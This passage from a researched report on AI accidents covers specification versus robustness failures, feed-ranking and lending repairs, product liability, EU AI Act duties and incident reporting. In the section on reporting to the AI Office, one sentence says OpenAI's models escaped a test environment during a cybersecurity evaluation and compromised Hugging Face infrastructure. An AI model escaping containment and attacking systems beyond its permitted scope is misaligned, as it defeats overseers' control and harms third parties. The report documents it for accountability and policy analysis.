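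A developer may compromise by mixing the old label with a new one, which leaves part of the fault in place. Suppose care costs one unit of money per unit of illness for patients in group A, but 0.75 for patients in group B. If a programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of 6 or more, it admits patients in group A at an illness level of 6 and those in group B at 8. If the label is instead half cost and half illness, and the cutoff stays at 6, group B's level falls to about 6.9, while group A's remains 6.

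On social media the usual label is engagement, meaning whether a user will reply, share or linger. An alternative is what users say they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on Twitter (now X). The study recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

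| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with newest first (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| User's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| User's wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| User's wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

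Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking, so the system was doing its task. But users valued the political tweets it picked less than the newest ones.

The researchers then built a third feed from the same 20 or so tweets, using the ten that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other side, because users wanted to see less from their opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

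That drawback might be smaller on a real platform, which could search millions of tweets, instead of 20, for civil ones from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets that users wanted equally by choosing the less hostile one, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more tweets from their own side.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Changing a system's goal can also introduce a new fault. In January 2018 Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said such interaction would be better for people's well-being than passively watching videos. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to report in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the company also wanted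 to stop a decline in comments and other engagement.

Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" with points. A like was worth one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30. These points were then multiplied by factors that depended on how well the people knew each other. The angry face earned the same five points as the other reactions, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Before any multipliers, a post with 500 likes and no comments would score 500, while one with 50 likes and 20 long, furious comments would score 650.

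By August 2018 Facebook's tests showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. But its researchers also found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Complaints like this are weak evidence alone, since parties and publishers may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own choices, and Facebook replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Facebook's user surveys are stronger evidence, because many users said in the summer of 2018 that the quality of their feeds had fallen.

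This was a specification failure because the ranking produced more interactions, as intended, but its formula counted quarrels as meaningful ones. Facebook may have set the weights hastily. In an internal note quoted by CNN Business, someone at the company asked how rigorous research could determine the value of a like relative to a comment "in a little over one month". A spokeswoman said that considerable research had gone into the change and that Facebook had tested several versions.

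A better test would have asked people in high-scoring exchanges whether they found those exchanges meaningful. Facebook would have had to repeat the test some months after the launch, because publishers change what they write only once they have learned what the new ranking rewards. A trial on a small share of users gives publishers little reason to adapt, so it can miss this effect.

### Adding a penalty or a constraint

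If the objective is right but incomplete, the developer can keep it and subtract a penalty for the harm. A feed might rank items by engagement − λ × harm, where λ sets how heavily harm counts.

| | Engagement | Harm | Score if λ = 0.3 | Score if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Item B | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.685 | 0.65 |

The scores are equal when 0.9 − 0.4λ = 0.7 − 0.05λ, which gives λ = 0.2 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.57. Above that value, B ranks first.

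Choosing λ is a value judgement. At λ = 0.57, the platform treats avoiding 0.35 units of harm as worth 0.2 units of engagement, and no one can tell from click data whether that rate is right. An investigator should record who chose λ and what they considered.

The harm score is also a proxy. If the software that rates harm doesn't recognise sarcasm and gives item A 0.1 instead of 0.4, B ranks first only when λ is above 4. Raising λ would be a poor fix, because it would also push down harmless items whose harm scores are too high.

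A constraint sets a limit on harm instead of a penalty for it. A rule against showing anything with a harm score above 0.2 excludes item A however engaging it is. Constraints suit harms that a company shouldn't trade for profit, and people can easily check whether a system obeys them. For example, a constraint could require scheduling software to give two weeks' notice of every shift. The weakness of constraints is that they don't penalize harm just below the limit, so an item with a harm score of 0.19 is treated as if it were harmless.

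Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested a penalty on real feeds. In their experiment, 9,386 people installed a browser extension that could change their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 American presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative amounted to a penalty with λ = 1, because it scored each post by the average of its constructive qualities, such as compassion and reasoning, minus the average of its harmful ones, such as insults and moral outrage.

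This feed reduced affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other) by 0.042 standard deviations. A version that rewarded constructive qualities without the penalty had no statistically significant effect, but the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

Across all five alternatives, the gap in warmth fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as it had grown over two and a half years of rising polarisation. Well-being and support for partisan violence did not change significantly. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a platform can't assume that such a change will reduce use much. In another experiment, reported by Northwestern University (2026), a feed that ranked toxic posts and the most prolific posters lower reduced exposure to toxic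 content without spoiling people's enjoyment.

These effects are small, but a platform could probably achieve larger ones, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and publishers had no reason to change what they posted.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Sometimes the label is acceptable and the developer can reduce the harm to a group by choosing a different model, because many models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 60 in group A and 50 in group B would repay.

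| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70 | 40 | 10, all in A | 10, all in B | 90% |
| Model 2 | 60 | 50 | 5 in each group | 5 in each group | 90% |

A lender interested only in repayment has no reason to prefer model 1, and model 2 cuts the gap in approvals from 30 points to 10. American lawyers call model 2 a less discriminatory alternative. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful even without intent if such an alternative would meet the same business need. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule that ends its use of this doctrine in lending, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Lenders still may not use neutral-looking criteria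 as stand-ins for characteristics such as race, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. The rule gives lenders less legal reason to search for alternatives, but searching for them is still just as effective a way to repair a model.

#### How often an alternative exists

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a company willing to make some effort can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model than the one it has. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show mathematically that such models exist in most reasonable settings. They also prove that finding one is computationally intractable in general, but argue that this is unlikely to stop a company from finding one in practice. A company that trains only one model is relying on luck, because a model picked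 at random from equally accurate ones may be significantly more discriminatory than the best of them, according to work cited in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026).

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, retrained three common types of model thousands of times on public data sets about lending, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy generally varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percent.

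They also propose a rule for when to stop training new models. The company divides the cost of training one more model by the value it places on a unit of reduced disparity. It stops when a cautious upper estimate of the expected reduction in disparity from another model falls below that figure. The company can show this calculation to a court.

Each training run used a sample of only 3,000 cases. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to differ less. The company should also check its chosen model on fresh cases, because the smallest gap among 60 models is probably due partly to luck.

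#### A dispute at a real lender

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes a search for a fairer alternative to the machine learning model that Upstart uses to assess borrowers. Relman Colfax, a law firm, acted as independent monitor under an agreement between Upstart and two advocacy groups. It found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a lower rate, and identified an alternative that would probably have been viable and reduced the gap. In the monitor's experience, alternatives commonly lose some accuracy, because the developer has already optimised the existing model for accuracy.

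Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much loss was acceptable. Suppose the current model scores 80.0, give or take 1.0, and the alternative scores 79.6. The monitor would accept the alternative because 79.6 is within that margin. Upstart measures the difference directly and might find a loss of 0.4, give or take 0.1, which is clearly real.

Upstart's method is better for finding out whether the alternative is less accurate, but it doesn't show whether a loss of 0.4 matters. A company's existing rules may help decide that. If the company accepts a 5% drop in performance before rebuilding a model, it can hardly call a smaller drop unacceptable when the purpose is to reduce discrimination.

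#### When the search is the wrong repair

Searches like this generally take the label as given, as Laufer and colleagues do explicitly. Such searches would not have repaired the hospital algorithm that predicted cost. Selecting Black and White patients at equal rates would still have left out too many Black patients, because they were sicker on average. If there is reason to doubt the label, the developer should change it before comparing selection rates.

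### Changing the decision that follows the score

Some systems don't need retraining because the harm comes from how people use accurate output. Chicago's police, for example, could have kept the gunfire detector but answered its alerts only when officers were free, and measured whether they then responded to emergency calls faster.

A common change is to have a person decide the case, using the score as advice. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which child-protection workers could see an algorithm's predictions while choosing which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and Black children came under less surveillance. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk but did not simply follow the predictions. The workers' discussion notes suggest that the algorithm drew their attention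 to other useful information.

Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone, though they did not test full automation. This is encouraging for decisions where people have information that the model lacks. It doesn't mean that human review will correct a bad label, since doctors corrected only a small part of the hospital algorithm's bias. Lowering that algorithm's threshold would have admitted more patients but still ranked them in the wrong order.

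### Changing who sets the objective

A better formula achieves little if the people in charge reject it for lowering the score on the old objective. Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to a boost for posts that the algorithm predicted would draw shares or comments down a long chain of reshares. Reducing the boost for civic and health information cut the spread of false content in early tests, and the company made that change in the spring of 2020. Hagey and Horwitz describe an internal memo about extending the change by Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these issues. She wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing it but that the company would not launch it if it materially reduced the interaction score.

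One answer is to let users choose how to rank their feeds. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. This respects differences in taste, but it doesn't represent people outside the platform, who also live with the effects of more hostile politics. Users may also choose to hear less from their opponents, as on Twitter.

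#### Impact assessments and consultation

An impact assessment is a prediction of a system's effects, made before anyone commits to using it. To prevent integration harm, Hoffmann recommends one for each use of a system. The assessors examine the technology and the setting, and consult the people the system will affect. Consulting Starbucks staff, for example, would very likely have brought up the erratic shifts. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces many of these ideas to environmental law. It also calls for tests of how sensitive the results are to errors, a way to correct mistakes, and audits by the public or a third party.

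Two cases from earlier in the process show what outside participation can change:

| | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's welfare model | The city dropped some variables, including age, after the Participation Council objected | The city continued for 20 months after the council called for an end to the project |
| Upstart's lending model | Upstart stopped grouping colleges by average admission-test scores, and searched for alternatives whenever a group's approval rate was below 90% of the comparison group's | Upstart rejected the monitor's rule on how much accuracy to give up |

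In both cases outsiders had more influence over inputs and tests than over the objective. Two cases are too few to establish a general pattern. Neither had a comparison project without outsiders, so the developers might have made some of these changes anyway.

Critics object that a company can fill in every form such exercises require and change nothing. Relman Colfax raises this concern about fairness testing. Lenders may search elaborately for alternative models but rarely adopt one if it must exactly match the current model's accuracy. In Amsterdam, a privacy officer and a consultancy approved a plan whose bias tests left out parents.

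The objection is convincing when the assessment comes after the contract, or when nobody involved can delay the launch. An investigator can check both from the dates and the minutes, then list each concern raised and what the developer did about it. If the design didn't change, the assessment probably had no effect on the system. It is still useful evidence, because it shows what the people responsible knew before the accident. A deployer can make an assessment harder to ignore by agreeing in advance which results would stop the project.

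### Withdrawing the system

Withdrawing a system is the right repair when no available version does better than a realistic alternative, or when people reasonably reject its purpose. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after a disappointing pilot, but the Participation Council had objected to the very idea of screening everyone by algorithm.

A deployer can also withdraw part of a system, as Facebook did when it reduced the reshare boost for civic and health information only. This preserves more of the system's useful functions, but the deployer has to identify the sensitive cases correctly.

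Removing a system doesn't necessarily undo the harm it caused. Stray and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that gave users newest-first feeds and found no effect on polarisation. One possible reason, which Milli and colleagues discuss, is that engagement ranking has already influenced what people post and whom they follow, so its effects remain in a newest-first feed. The deployer should therefore keep measuring the harm after withdrawing the system, and also measure the errors of any replacement.

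### Repairs that leave the task alone

Companies often respond to a specification failure with the tools they use for robustness failures. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to track down these exploits. Removing false or abusive posts one at a time protects some readers, but publishers had the same reason to provoke furious comments as long as the algorithm counted each one as much as 30 likes. Predicting comments more accurately would have helped the algorithm find the posts that provoked them.

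More testing doesn't help if it uses the same measure. Facebook's tests in August 2018 gave mostly good results because they counted comments and daily users, and a larger trial would have made the company more confident in the same result. Users' complaints about quality came from surveys, which measured something the formula didn't include.

A good repair can look like a fault when it is judged by the old measure. A hospital that accepted a new model only if it predicted cost as well as the old model did would have rejected the model trained on illness. The deployer should therefore state, before retraining, how much performance on the old measure it is willing to lose.

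## Reporting the accident and assigning responsibility

Lawyers distinguished two similar kinds of faulty product long before anyone deployed AI. In American law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as when a few bottles leave the factory with cracked glass. It has a design defect if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, as when every car of a model has its fuel tank where a rear-end collision will rupture it. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning.

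A robustness failure is like a manufacturing defect, since the product falls short of its maker's specification, and a specification failure is like a design defect. The difference affects what an injured person has to prove. For a manufacturing defect, it is generally enough to show that the product departed from its design and caused the injury, however careful the manufacturer was. For a design defect, many American courts also require evidence that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. An investigator's experiments can provide that evidence. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a workable alternative existed by retraining the hospital algorithm to predict illness instead of cost.

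### Where a learned model's errors fall

The parallel is less neat for systems that learn. Suppose a skin-cancer app misses a melanoma on dark skin. The patient's lawyer could call this a manufacturing defect, because the developer intended the app to find cancer on any skin and the trained model failed to do so. Training also resembles manufacturing in that it produced the model's parameters without anyone choosing them one by one. The developer could reply that every customer has an identical copy, so nothing went wrong with this one. On that view, the error follows from decisions about data and testing, and the patient has to show that better decisions were possible.

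Courts may disagree because "intended design" can mean the app's purpose or the method for building it. The app departs from its purpose, but it is what the method produces. The second reading, the developer's, fits existing law better, because if every unwanted output counted as a departure from design, the law of design defects would cover almost nothing. Courts may therefore treat a robustness failure in a learned model as a design defect, while a corrupted download that affects one phone would still be a manufacturing defect.

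Accidents that result from underspecified training are harder to classify legally. If a developer trains 50 copies of a model that differ only in their random seed, and happens to release one that is unusually bad with blurred pictures, that copy departs from the other 49, but every customer receives it. An accident report should describe facts like these and leave the legal label to the court.

### Verdicts on social media and chatbots

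On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who says she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict came a day after another in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The jury awarded $6 million over designs that kept users hooked (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July both companies appealed.

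If the verdict stands, it will be an important example of liability for a system that did its task. The platforms were good at keeping people's attention, and the harm came from pursuing that goal without enough regard for users' health. Whether the harm counts as an accident depends on what the companies knew. Evidence that they foresaw it and carried on would make the case more like one of reckless disregard.

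Some critics of Meta are uneasy about the verdicts against it. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns readers to think about what they are applauding. Such cases are difficult partly because a feed's design is hard to separate from its content. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but endless scrolling holds people's attention only if the posts interest them. A court therefore needs evidence that the design contributed to the harm, for example from an experiment that changes the design and keeps the posts the same.

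Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot app heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the claim that it lacked age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

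The same month, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. This was a robustness failure, but the malfunction alone did not make OpenAI liable. Walters lost partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and he had not shown that the company was negligent or that he had suffered any damage.

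Responsibility can also fall on the deployer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave incorrect information about the airline's refund rules. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must apply the new version, Directive 2024/2853, from 9 December 2026. It covers products put on the market after that date, while the old rules still cover earlier ones.

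The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were not at fault. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, explains that as long as a manufacturer controls the software, it can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to provide a security update. He adds that five days before the deadline for adopting the directive into national law, Austria's government had not sent its bill to parliament. People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so an injured person in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older national law.

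A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after release. The patient with the missed melanoma would not have to prove which kind of defect the app had.

The kind of failure still affects how easy a case is to prove. Courts can presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the injury. That helps someone whose car brakes hard on an empty road, but does little for someone harmed by a system that pursued a bad objective without any obvious malfunction. Two other rules are more useful in that case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that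 a defect is likely.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination alone, so an unfair loan refusal or a needless welfare investigation would fall outside it. The loss of PocketOS's database would too, because the data belonged to a business. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people even if it wasn't at fault, but not for money the agent loses.

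A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims, including some of these, easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. Parliament's centrist groups are divided over whether to revive such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

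### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies before and after an accident, whether or not anyone sues. Most of the duties relevant to accidents apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI safety components in products covered by the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices, and systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and welfare. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the duties.

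| Duty | Use in an investigation | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Developers must state accuracy levels in the instructions, which gives investigators a written standard to test against | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Data quality and bias (Article 10) | Developers must examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination | The same dates |
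| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private deployers must record whom a system could harm before they use it | 2 December 2027 |
| Reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | Developers must report to national authorities and investigate | Disputed |

As of December 2026, the first three duties are not in force. Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital or welfare office may have good reasons to follow the rules early, but an investigator can't yet cite the rules as binding.

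Sources disagree about when the fourth duty, incident reporting, starts to apply. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the same 2027 and 2028 dates. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I. The text gives the earlier date some support, because the postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III and Article 73, which sets out the duty, is in Chapter IX. But the duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" are among those postponed. The later dates therefore seem more workable, though a cautious company could report now.

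One change in the 2026 regulation, the new Article 4a, already helps investigators test whether a system treats ethnic groups equally. The test requires data on people's ethnicity, whose use European privacy law tightly restricts. Article 4a lets developers and deployers use such data to find and correct bias if no other data would do. They must delete it afterwards and can't pass it to other parties, so an outside investigator may have to ask the company to run the test. The regulation doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias.

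Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required a report in this case but may not in future ones. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

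### Neutral systems with unequal effects

A system that never uses race or sex can still break discrimination law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants and had not been shown to predict job performance. Disparate-impact cases about employment now have three steps. The worker shows that a practice causes a disparity, and the employer then tries to show that the practice is job-related and necessary. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

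The two kinds of failure matter at different steps. A hiring tool with a robustness failure is hard to defend at the second step, because an employer can hardly claim to need a tool that doesn't identify good workers. A tool that accurately predicts a biased label may pass that step if the employer checks it only against the same label. Amazon's résumé tool could have looked valid by that standard, since it was good at finding people who resembled past hires. The worker would then need evidence of a better label at the third step.

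Raji and colleagues note that audits of hiring tools concentrate on the four-fifths rule and rarely mention whether the tool works. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. A tool that selects 60% of men and 45% of women fails, because the ratio is 75%. A tool that picked applicants at random would generally pass, even though it would be useless.

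American federal agencies have largely retreated from enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give this enforcement low priority, and a year later the consumer finance regulator dropped the doctrine in lending. Workers can still sue under federal employment law, because an executive order can't repeal an act of Congress. In May 2025 a judge in California allowed a claim that Workday's screening software disadvantaged applicants over 40 to proceed as a collective action. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated. Some states also have their own rules, such as an Illinois law in force since January 2026 that covers employers' use of AI with discriminatory effects.

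The European legal term for the same problem is indirect discrimination. European law generally prohibits a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Once the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove there was none. The protected characteristics vary by setting. For instance, EU law covers race in employment, housing, health care and other services, but age and religion mainly at work.

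In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software for ranking its riders was indirectly discriminatory. Riders who missed a booked shift without cancelling in time lost priority for later shifts, whatever their reason, so the software treated a rider on strike the same as one who had overslept. This was a specification failure because the software ranked riders as designed, but the design did not account for the reasons for an absence.

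### What an accident report must contain

Courts, regulators and researchers can use a report only if it lets them check the diagnosis. Imagine two disabled women in different states who each lose 24 hours of home care a week after their state introduces a formula. The headline is the same in both places, but the reports show different faults:

| What the report records | First state | Second state |
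|---|---|---|
| Hours that the written rules give her | 56 | 32 |
| Hours that the software gave her | 32 | 32 |
| Wrong results in a random sample of 20 people, judged by the written rules | 4 | 0 |
| Hours that an independent nurse thinks she needs | 56 | 56 |
| Diagnosis | Robustness failure | Specification failure |

A report with only the software's result and the nurse's opinion could not distinguish these cases. It also needs the design specification, what the system should have done under it, what the system did, and a separate measure of what mattered. It should give the date and source of each specification, the software version, the number of cases tested, and what people did with the output.

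The report should also give the evidence for the cause, including anything that would overturn the diagnosis. For the second woman, that might be an older version of the rules that gave her 56 hours. If the company refused to disclose its training label, the report should say so and leave the cause open.

Developers often have to report an accident before they can fully diagnose it. Under Article 73, a developer will have at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. Before telling the authorities, the developer must not change the system in ways that could affect later analysis of the causes. According to Latvijas Banka, draft guidance that the Commission published in 2025 explains how to assess causation and follow up an initial report.

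### What incident records show

The best-known count by mechanism is still Hoffmann's. She classed 89 of 200 random incidents from the AI Incident Database as "AI failures", a category that includes all biased output, so the true share in the database is probably between 38% and 51%. In another 48 incidents, she couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one, because too little was known about the system.

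More recent totals are larger but can't be used to answer the question. Hoffmann reports that the database gained 279 incidents between the start of 2025 and her report that October, bringing the total above 1,200. *Whose Risks Count?* covers 1,901, but it counts errors, bias and harmful design together as accidents.

None of these figures is a rate of harm, because they don't show how many AI systems were in use and one database entry can cover a single event or thousands of people. A rise in them may reflect more accidents, more AI or more reporters writing about it.

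The database relies on journalism, so it also favours certain kinds of accident. A wrongful arrest has a date, a victim and an obvious mistake, and at least 11 entries concern arrests after faulty face recognition. The harm from a working system is often spread over many people who don't know that software was involved. A patient whom the hospital algorithm ranked too low would never have heard from the care programme. Hoffmann therefore suspects that the database underrepresents integration harm.

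Uneven reporting can greatly distort accident statistics. Suppose robustness failures and harms from working systems each cause 100 accidents, and journalists report 40 of the first kind and five of the second. Robustness failures will then make up 89% of the records but only half of the accidents. Harms from working systems may be an exception when they involve racial or sexual bias, since these cases attract a lot of attention once someone discovers them.

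Researchers' choices can add to the imbalance. Raji and colleagues started with a database of more than 800 cases and kept the 283 that were reported as failures of the technology. That was sensible for a study of how AI fails, but their collection can't show how often working systems do harm.

Hoffmann recommends mandatory reporting with detailed information about the system involved. Such reporting would help most if it also covered harm that occurs without a malfunction. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident partly covers such harm, because it includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. But a company can report only harm it notices, and it may never notice harm to people its metrics leave out. Authorities would still need complaints from the public and independent tests of systems that appear to be working well.
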